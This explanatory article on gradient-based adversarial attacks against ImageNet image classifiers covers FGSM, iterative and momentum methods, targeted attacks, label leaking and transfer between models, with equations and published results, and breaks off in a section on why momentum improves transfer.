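# Targeted and untargeted gradient attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and ensemble adversarial training as a defence

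## Classifiers, perturbation budgets and transferred attacks

An adversarial example is an image altered, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a change too faint to see switched the network GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Many attacks follow the sign of the gradient. For each colour value in the image, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then changes it slightly in that direction. An image made to fool one classifier often fools another, so an attacker may not need access to the system under attack. Ensemble adversarial training defends against these transferred attacks by adding adversarial examples computed on other classifiers to the training data. Much of the research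 on attacks and defences uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose contest version has 1,000 categories.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which first reported them in deep networks and showed that they transfer between networks. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a label of their choosing, and made AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". To test transfer between networks trained on different images, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Digits altered to fool one network gave an identically built network from the other half an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same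 size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 (the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1), the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown adversarial examples against linear spam filters by 2004, and Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based method in 2013.

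### From pixels to a loss

Inception v3, a network that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, built for ImageNet, takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input x is a list of 268,203 numbers. Layers of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image) boil this list down to 1,000 logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

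$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i)}$$

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's label. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the output fits a given label y, and is simply the negative logarithm of the probability of that label:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

A toy classifier with three classes might output logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for car. The softmax gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the picture shows a dog, the loss on the true label is −log 0.844, or 0.17, and the loss on "cat" is 2.17.

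During training, an algorithm computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss changes with each colour value. The same procedure, backpropagation, supplies the answer in one backward pass through the network. The result, written ∇ₓJ, is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each colour value. A positive slope means that raising the value slightly raises the loss, and a negative slope means that lowering it does. For a small perturbation η, with gᵢ for the slope at value i,

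$$J(x + \eta,\, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\, \eta_i$$

Changes too small to notice can matter because their effects add up across all 268,203 values. Suppose the slopes average a millionth of a unit of loss per colour step, ignoring sign. If an attacker moves every value 16 steps in whichever direction raises the loss, and the slopes stay constant over that distance (only roughly true in a real network), the loss rises by 268,203 × 16 × 0.000001, or about 4.3. Starting from a loss of 0.17, that cuts the probability of the true label from 84% to about 1%. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the vulnerability of neural networks on this kind of accumulation, and their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), exploits it.

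### Two goals and one budget

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label that the attacker chose, the target class. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write both as optimisation problems over the altered image x*. The untargeted attacker pushes up the loss on the true label y:

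$$\max_{x^*} J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The targeted attacker pushes down the loss on the target class y*:

$$\min_{x^*} J(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

In both cases the loss is a proxy for the change of label the attacker wants. A targeted attack has certainly succeeded once the loss on the target class falls below 0.69, because that class then has more than half the probability. The loss at which an untargeted attack succeeds depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. It can be just above 0.69, if one class has most of the remainder, or as high as 6.9, where the true label's probability is one in a thousand.

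Making a classifier output one chosen label out of 999 wrong ones is much harder than making it output any of them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017, in which a team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks. Its untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences 78% of the time on average, and its targeted entry produced the chosen label 40% of the time. The two entries also used different surrogate models and update rules, so the difference in goal may not explain the whole gap. Still, every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

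The double bars with the ∞ sign denote the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Colour values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can end up with red between 104 and 136, green between 48 and 80, and blue between 184 and 216. Each of the three values then has 33 possibilities, which gives the pixel nearly 36,000 possible colours. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, since the result must be a valid image. Many papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 16/255, about 6% of the range.

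Under an L∞ bound, the attacker can change every pixel by the maximum amount at once. An L2 bound limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels heavily by leaving the others unchanged.

Neither norm measures what a person would notice. The definition that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* includes the condition that the altered input should still resemble a valid one to a human, and the budget is a crude numerical substitute for that condition. A budget of 16 is fairly generous, since the panda needed a change of only about one step in each colour value, the smallest an 8-bit image can record. A fixed budget does allow a fair comparison between attacks. The 2013 search for the smallest successful change does not control how large that change is, so Dong and colleagues left methods of that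 type out of their tables.

### What the attacker has access to

The surrogate model is the one whose gradients the attacker uses, and the victim model is the one the attacker wants to fool. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the victim are the same model, and the attacker knows its architecture and all its weights, so they can compute its exact gradient. Few real attackers have this much access. According to NIST, white-box attacks are still worth studying mainly because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

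Query-based attacks use the victim model's outputs instead of its gradients. The attacker submits many slightly different images, using each response to adjust the next image. Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities or logits, while decision-based attacks use only its predicted label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number, but an operator who monitors the traffic may still notice the attack.

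In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, with full white-box access to it, and then applies the example unchanged to the victim without having queried it. Kurakin and colleagues call this setting "black box without probing", and they say that from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data. Some attackers combine querying with transfer by training a surrogate to imitate the victim's answers. Dong and colleagues considered this impractical on ImageNet because it takes too many queries, and work on transferred attacks generally rules it out.

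The attacker in a transferred attack still has some knowledge of the victim, however. In most ImageNet experiments, the surrogate and the victim have the same 1,000 classes and were trained on the same photographs. The MNIST result, with models trained on separate halves of the data, suggests that attacks can transfer without shared training data, but considerably less well.

### The usual test

Dong and colleagues ran a test of the kind that most later papers repeat. They picked 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, all of which every model in the study labelled correctly, since an image that a model already gets wrong would count as a success for an attack that did nothing. The budget was 16. Iterative attacks took ten steps, each of which moved a colour value by 1.6, so that a value pushed the same way every time would just reach the limit. The researchers computed the perturbations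 on one model and then counted errors on the others. For N images the success rate of an untargeted attack on a victim f is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[ f(x_i^*) \neq y_i \right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. For a targeted attack the statement becomes f(xᵢ*) = yᵢ*.

Attacks should be judged by their success on models that were not used to craft them, because white-box success is a poor guide to transfer. A basic iterative attack on Inception v3 fooled that model on all 1,000 images. The same altered images fooled Inception v4, a close relative, 22.8% of the time and a 152-layer ResNet 16.2% of the time.

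The setting has changed little since. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transferred attacks with the same budget and step size, using ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Like many other papers, it uses 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images that date from the 2017 contest. The contest's organisers gathered pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. The budget in the contest varied from 4 to 16. The standard test has known flaws, but its stability makes results from different years roughly comparable.

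A handful of models recur as surrogates and victims:

- Inception v3 has fewer than 25 million weights and mislabels 21.2% of ordinary ImageNet validation images.
- Inception v4 is a more uniform design with more modules and an error rate of 20.0%. It comes from Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016), in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*.
- Inception-ResNet v2, from the same paper, has residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Its error rate is 19.9%.
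- ResNets use such shortcuts throughout, which makes very deep networks trainable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, went up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet contest.
- Vision transformers do without convolutions. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into patches and fed the sequence to a transformer, the standard architecture for language.

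The first three are closely related, and early papers relied on them heavily. Transferring from one Inception network to another is a fairly easy test for an attack. When Wang and colleagues computed a basic iterative attack on a 50-layer ResNet, it fooled Inception v3 on 17.7% of the images and a vision transformer on 7.5%.

The word "ensemble" has two meanings in this literature. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a perturbation that fools all of them will probably fool another model too. In ensemble adversarial training, the ensemble is the set of models that supply adversarial examples for training a single new model. The new model classifies images on its own, although its name usually includes "ens", as in Inc-v3ens3 or IncRes-v2ens. Both meanings can apply in one experiment. Dong and colleagues attacked six surrogates together, including two ensemble-trained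 models, to fool a third ensemble-trained model that they had held out.

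## One-step and iterative gradient sign attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on the approximation that a small perturbation η changes the loss by the sum of gᵢηᵢ over all colour values, where gᵢ is the slope at value i. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Under a maximum-norm bound, changing one value uses up none of the allowance of the others, so the attacker can treat each value separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, whether the slope is steep or almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore kept only the signs:

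$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and no other perturbation within the budget can raise it more. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass.

Take a pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 and slopes of 0.003, −0.001 and 0.0002. With a budget of 16, FGSM turns it into 136, 48 and 216, for a predicted rise in the loss of 16 × 0.0042, or 0.067. If the attacker moved the values in proportion to their slopes, the changes would be 16, −5.3 and 1.1, and the predicted rise only 0.054. Under an L2 bound, by contrast, the proportional step is the best one, because a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. Dong and colleagues call that version the fast gradient method (FGM):

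$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x, y)\|_2}$$

### Signs that agree and signs that cancel

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the weakness of neural networks on the accumulation of small changes across many inputs. This effect is easiest to calculate in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With ε and m fixed, the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

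An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.001 and the budget is 16/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1), a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights moves the score by 0.0627 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 9.4. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of values. If the weights are all about the same size, that sum is 0.0627 × 0.001 × 388, or about 0.02. Matching the signs is therefore nearly 400 times as effective, although both perturbations change every colour value by the same amount.

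For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also attacked a deeper network, which FGSM fooled on 89.4% of digits after ordinary training. Training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced this to 86.2%, and training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

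Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains their vulnerability to attack. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network linear within each of many regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many of these regions, more than lines in random directions tend to cross. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The attack can still work, since the loss can rise along a line even if its slope keeps changing.

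The changing slopes limit what one step can achieve. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that FGSM gave an ImageNet classifier an error rate of 63% to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32 colour steps. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference because slopes measured at the original image are a poor guide 32 colour steps away.

### Many small steps

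The obvious remedy is to take a small step, measure the slopes again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method", in a study of whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. Most later papers call it I-FGSM. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
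2. Compute the slope of the loss at every colour value of the current image.
3. Move each value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T updates are complete.

As a formula, with t counting the updates:

$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)) \right\}$$

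The clipping function works on each value i separately:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\left\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\right\}$$

Suppose the budget is 16, and the loss rises until a certain pixel value has increased by 6, then falls. FGSM increases the value by 16, far past the peak. I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 reaches 6.4 after four steps, where the slope is negative, so the remaining six steps alternate between 4.8 and 6.4.

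Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and set the number of iterations to ε + 4 or 1.25ε, whichever was smaller. For ε = 16 that makes 20 iterations, four more than a pixel value needs to reach the limit. Dong and colleagues divided ε by the number of iterations, which gave a step size of α = ε/T = 1.6 for 10 iterations. No value can then exceed the limit, so clipping is needed only to keep values between 0 and 255. A value that goes up in seven iterations and down in three ends 6.4 above where it started.

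Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from random points within the budget, where I-FGSM begins from the original image. *Torchattacks* (2020), a code library, writes the start as

$$x_0^* = x + \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

where U draws a separate random number for every colour value. The "projection" in the name means returning the image to the nearest point within the budget, which for a maximum-norm bound is just clipping.

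Random starts let the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result. To check whether a single run misses much, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). The runs ended far apart, in directions almost at right angles, but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD. Their experiments did not include ImageNet and do not rule out rare peaks in the loss that gradients fail to find. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness. A one-step attack can also have a random start, and this version, R+FGSM, matters for models trained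 on one-step examples.

### Aiming at a class

To make an attack targeted, the attacker replaces the true label with the target class y* and moves down the slope instead of up:

$$x^* = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y^*))$$

I-FGSM changes in the same way, with a minus sign before α. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted attack because untargeted ones on ImageNet often produce dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. As the target they chose the class to which the model gives the lowest probability for the original image:

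$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{k}\; p(k \mid x)$$

For a good classifier this least likely class usually has nothing to do with the picture, so success means calling a dog an aeroplane.

A one-step attack can make a classifier mislabel an image, but it almost never produces a chosen target class. Dong and colleagues ran white-box targeted attacks on groups of six models at once, with a budget of 48. The one-step attack produced the target class on at most 0.5% of images, while 20 iterations produced it on at least 99.6%. One step towards the least likely class is still useful as an untargeted attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that, with a budget of 16, it cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 78.4% to 29.5%. Transferring a targeted attack to another model is much harder, so researchers have designed special loss functions for it.

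Targeting the least likely class also solved a problem that Kurakin and colleagues found when they trained on adversarial examples. They trained an Inception v3 partly on FGSM images, and it was more accurate on photographs that FGSM had altered with a budget of 16 (87.0%) than on ordinary photographs (76.6%). They named this "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a single step is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the model classifies an adversarial example correctly when the attacker used the true label to make it, but incorrectly when the attacker did not.

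An attack on the least likely class avoids this because it picks its target from the model's output without using the true label, so the perturbation adds no information about that label beyond what was already in the image. When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested with the one-step version, accuracy was, as expected, higher on ordinary images (77.3%) than on altered ones (72.0%). The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. For testing, they recommended attacks that use the model's predicted label, which also avoid using the true label. Training on such examples worked poorly, however, giving only 40.0% accuracy against FGSM, compared with 72.2% after training on the least likely class.

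*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that explanation. It reports higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the adversarial images were made without the true labels. It argues that adversarial training itself is the cause, because after training on one-step examples, a small step along the gradient can lower the loss and so help the model. This is the same symptom but not label leaking as Kurakin and colleagues defined it, and both mechanisms could operate at once. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a random start prevents label leaking in one-step training. That fits either explanation, because a random start makes the perturbation less predictable and also moves the point at which the attacker measures the gradient. Under either explanation, high accuracy against FGSM is weak evidence that a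 model trained on FGSM examples is robust.

### Stronger on the surrogate, weaker on the victim

I-FGSM is clearly better than FGSM against the model whose gradients it uses, but usually worse against other models. Dong and colleagues measured both attacks on four undefended models, with a budget of 16 and ten iterations for I-FGSM. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent, with white-box results in bold.

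| Surrogate | Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | FGSM | **72.3** | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Inception v3 | I-FGSM | **100.0** | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Inception v4 | FGSM | 32.7 | **61.0** | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Inception v4 | I-FGSM | 35.8 | **99.9** | 24.7 | 19.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | FGSM | 32.6 | 28.1 | **55.3** | 25.8 |
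| Inception-ResNet v2 | I-FGSM | 37.8 | 20.8 | **99.6** | 22.8 |
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | 35.0 | 28.2 | 27.5 | **72.9** |
| ResNet-152 | I-FGSM | 26.7 | 22.7 | 21.2 | **98.6** |

When Inception v3 is the surrogate, iterating the attack gains almost 28 points on Inception v3 itself but loses more than five on Inception v4. I-FGSM transfers worse than the one-step attack in ten of the twelve surrogate-victim pairs. In both exceptions, the victim is Inception v3 and the surrogate is a closely related model.

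Kurakin and colleagues had noticed the pattern a year earlier, using two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Of the adversarial examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second for FGSM, 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for the iterative attack on the least likely class. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM almost disappeared when they counted the second copy's errors on all the altered images, which were 52% and 51%, because I-FGSM fooled the first copy more often and so had more examples to transfer. The least-likely-class attack still produced a much lower error rate of 32%, not much above the rate of about 22% on ordinary photographs.

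Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks "overfit to specific network parameters", but did not investigate further. Dong and colleagues developed the idea by comparing an attack to training a model. The attacker adjusts an image instead of weights, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the victim corresponds to new data. FGSM "underfits" because it relies on a linear approximation that fails over 16 colour steps, so it often fails to fool even the surrogate. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and therefore "overfits". Two networks trained for the same task have roughly similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small irregular regions of its own. A perturbation that moves an image into one of these regions works only on that network.

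Dong and colleagues have some direct evidence for this account. When they increased the number of iterations from one to ten, I-FGSM gradually became less successful against other models, much as a model that trains for too long does worse on new data. In a 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues also found that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and transfers worst among the gradient-based attacks they tested.

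A larger overall perturbation may also help an attack to transfer, as Dong and colleagues mention. Both attacks can change each colour value by up to 16 steps. FGSM moves practically every value by the full 16, while I-FGSM leaves many closer to where they started because their slopes changed sign along the way. Dong and colleagues' test of I-FGSM with more iterations does not separate the effect of perturbation size from overfitting.

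A larger budget helps attacks transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled theirs from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the victim rose by more than 20%. *Season* (2026) reports results for an iterative attack with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients into each step. Halving the budget from 16 to 8 lowered the average success rate on eight victims by 13.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on which of five surrogates the attacker used.

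### What the sign throws away

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of every slope. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of two slopes, 0.8 and 0.00000001. The sign turns both into 1, although the second colour value has practically no effect on the loss. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure the distortion as the angle θ between a gradient g with D entries and its sign:

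$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}$$

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes and ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The angle is zero only if all the slopes are equally steep. For slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, it is 33.7 degrees. If the slopes follow a bell curve, it is about 37 degrees, and it is larger if a few slopes are much steeper than the rest.

The proof that the sign is the best step concerns only a single step that uses the whole budget. In an iterative attack, the budget limits only the total change, so each step need not move every value equally far. An attacker could move the values with steep slopes quickly and the others slowly, and still clip every value to within 16 of its original.

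Simply removing the sign from PGD, however, usually makes it slightly weaker in white-box attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tuned the step size for each version and attacked models trained to resist adversarial examples. On a CIFAR-10 model, seven steps with the sign brought 86.9% of the values to the limit of the budget and left the model with 43.2% accuracy. With the raw gradient, only 59.1% of the values reached the limit, and accuracy was 44.5%. Yang and colleagues traced part of the weakness to clipping after every step, which erases the differences in size that the raw gradient had preserved. Their own method keeps a running total δ that may exceed the budget, and clips only the copy that goes into the network:

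$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha \cdot \nabla J(x + \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_t),\, y)$$

After the last step, Yang and colleagues clip δ itself. This reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 42.9%. Against a wide 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 19.4% with the sign, 21.8% with the raw gradient and 19.0% with the new method. The sign is therefore not essential, but replacing it gains little in white-box attacks. The sign also narrows the search for a good step size. For the signed attack, they tried seven sizes, from a fifth of the budget to twice that budget. Raw gradients are so small that the other two versions needed multipliers from 1 to 10,000 and beyond.

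The gains are larger in transferred attacks. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign in I-FGSM with the gradient itself, scaled to keep the L2 length of each step the same, and kept the clipping. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, success on Inception v4 rose from 29.4% to 41.9%. A second version ranks the 268,203 input values by slope, from flattest to steepest, and sets the scale so that the value at rank 120,000 moves by exactly α. The values with steeper slopes, about 55% of the total, then move further than α, and success reached 48.7%. Cheng and colleagues chose that rank by its average success on the victims in their test, which a real attacker could not do, so 48.7% somewhat overstates what the second version would achieve in practice.

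Han and colleagues compress the differences between slopes. They take the logarithm of each slope's size, standardise the results, and map them into the range from 0 to 2 before restoring the signs. For example, slopes of 0.8 and 0.00000001 become 1.46 and 0.54. When I-FGSM attacks made on Inception v3 were transferred to Inception v4, this change raised their success rate from 21.7% to 31.4%. In both studies, the modified I-FGSM still fooled its surrogate on every image, so iterating does not by itself make an attack transfer as badly as it does in the table.

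Comparisons between attacks with and without the sign are fair only if the perturbations are of similar size. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, FGM transfers from Inception v3 to Inception v4 with 41.0% success, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. They gave both perturbations the same L2 length, but FGM may change individual colour values by much more than 16. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on examples made by scaling the whole gradient to an L2 length of at most 16. For an Inception v3 image, this is a typical change of no more than about 0.03 colour steps per value, and training on these examples gave the model no useful protection.

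Dropping the sign helps much less in more advanced attacks. Once Cheng and colleagues had added momentum, their first version raised success on Inception v4 only from 55.1% to 56.2%, and their second raised it to 59.0%. The sums of past gradients were so large that clipping cut off most of the values. Han and colleagues' rescaling raised success from 83.3% to 86.2% when combined with momentum and random changes to the input image. Most later attacks keep the sign and mainly change the gradient it is applied to.

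## Momentum in the iterative attack

I-FGSM uses only the current gradient at each step, so a colour value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up close to where it started. In their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues based each step on a running sum of all the gradients so far. They took the idea from a technique for speeding up optimisation that Boris Polyak published in 1964. It is usually called the heavy-ball method, because a heavy ball rolls over small bumps and dips in a surface.

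The attack works like this:

1. Set the step size α to ε/T and the running sum g to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute slopes.
4. Multiply the running sum by a decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
5. Move each colour value by α in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the running sum.
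6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T updates are complete.

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varies a lot between iterations. The cross-entropy loss is one reason for this variation. The absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the logits add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the surrogate assigns to the true label. This sum is 0.02 when p is 99%, and 1.98 once the attack has cut p to 1%. Without normalisation, the late gradients would far outweigh the early ones. Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would also work.

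An example image with only two colour values shows the effect of the running sum. Suppose the budget is 16, μ is 1, and both attacks take four steps of size 4 with the same gradients. The absolute values of the slopes in each gradient add up to 1, so normalising changes nothing.

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM: total change | Running sum | MI-FGSM: total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (4, 4) |
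| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (8, 0) | (1.3, 0.1) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (12, 4) | (1.9, 0.5) | (12, 12) |
| 4 | (0.7, −0.3) | (16, 0) | (2.6, 0.2) | (16, 16) |

The second slope alternates between 0.4 and −0.3, so I-FGSM alternately raises and lowers the second value and leaves it unchanged at the end. In the running sum, the alternating slopes mostly cancel but leave a small positive remainder, so MI-FGSM raises the value at every step and uses its whole budget. On the second and fourth steps it moves against the current slope, which lowers the predicted loss on the surrogate by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, whereas I-FGSM would have raised it by 1.2. In a real attack, the gradients depend on where the image has moved, so the two attacks would soon have different slopes.

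The decay factor μ matters even in this small case. With μ = 0, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 0.5, the second entry of the running sum is −0.1 after two steps, and MI-FGSM oscillates exactly as I-FGSM does. The entry stays positive throughout only if μ is above 0.75.

### Results and settings

Momentum more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM in ten of the twelve transfers that Dong and colleagues tested between undefended models. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the rate rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. The largest gain was from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v4, where the rate rose from 20.8% to 62.1%. The table gives the untargeted success rates of MI-FGSM in percent, with white-box results in bold.

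| Surrogate | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | **100.0** | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 65.6 | **99.9** | 54.9 | 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | **99.5** | 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 | **98.5** |

Averaged over the twelve transfers, the success rate is 24.2% for I-FGSM, 28.6% for FGSM and 52.4% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum barely changes white-box success, so the attacker no longer has to choose between an attack that reliably fools the surrogate and one that transfers better.

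Dong and colleagues tested decay factors (μ) from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer success had a single peak near μ = 1, where the running sum gives every past gradient equal weight. A value well above 1 gives the oldest gradients the most weight. With μ = 2 and ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the last update and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so the attack becomes more like FGSM. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the test with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as the surrogate and found that values of 1.0 and 1.2 worked best.

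The number of steps affects I-FGSM much more than MI-FGSM. I-FGSM transfers worse as the number of steps grows, but MI-FGSM kept a high success rate when Dong and colleagues went from one step to ten. The usual setting of ten steps therefore understates how well I-FGSM can transfer. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, I-FGSM succeeded on average 36.1% of the time with the default settings and 51.6% with its best ones, while MI-FGSM rose only from 55.6% to 56.7%. Tuning both attacks thus cut the gap from 19.5 points to 5.1. However, VGG-16, the surrogate in these experiments, may suit short attacks better than Inception v3, on which one-step FGSM falls far behind MI-FGSM.

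Tests with default settings also underestimate how well these attacks work on a commercial system. Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 to alter 100 images and submitted them to Google's image-recognition service. Five iterative attacks, four of them with momentum, fooled it 23.6% of the time on average, and tuning the settings alone added 11.6 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40 with a fixed step size of 1, so larger budgets meant more steps. Success against ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation than the other two.

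### Steadier directions or larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues give two explanations for the better transfer. They favour the idea that momentum steadies the direction of the updates, which helps move the image out of small regions that only the surrogate misclassifies. As evidence, they found that the cosine similarity between successive updates (1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM throughout the attack.

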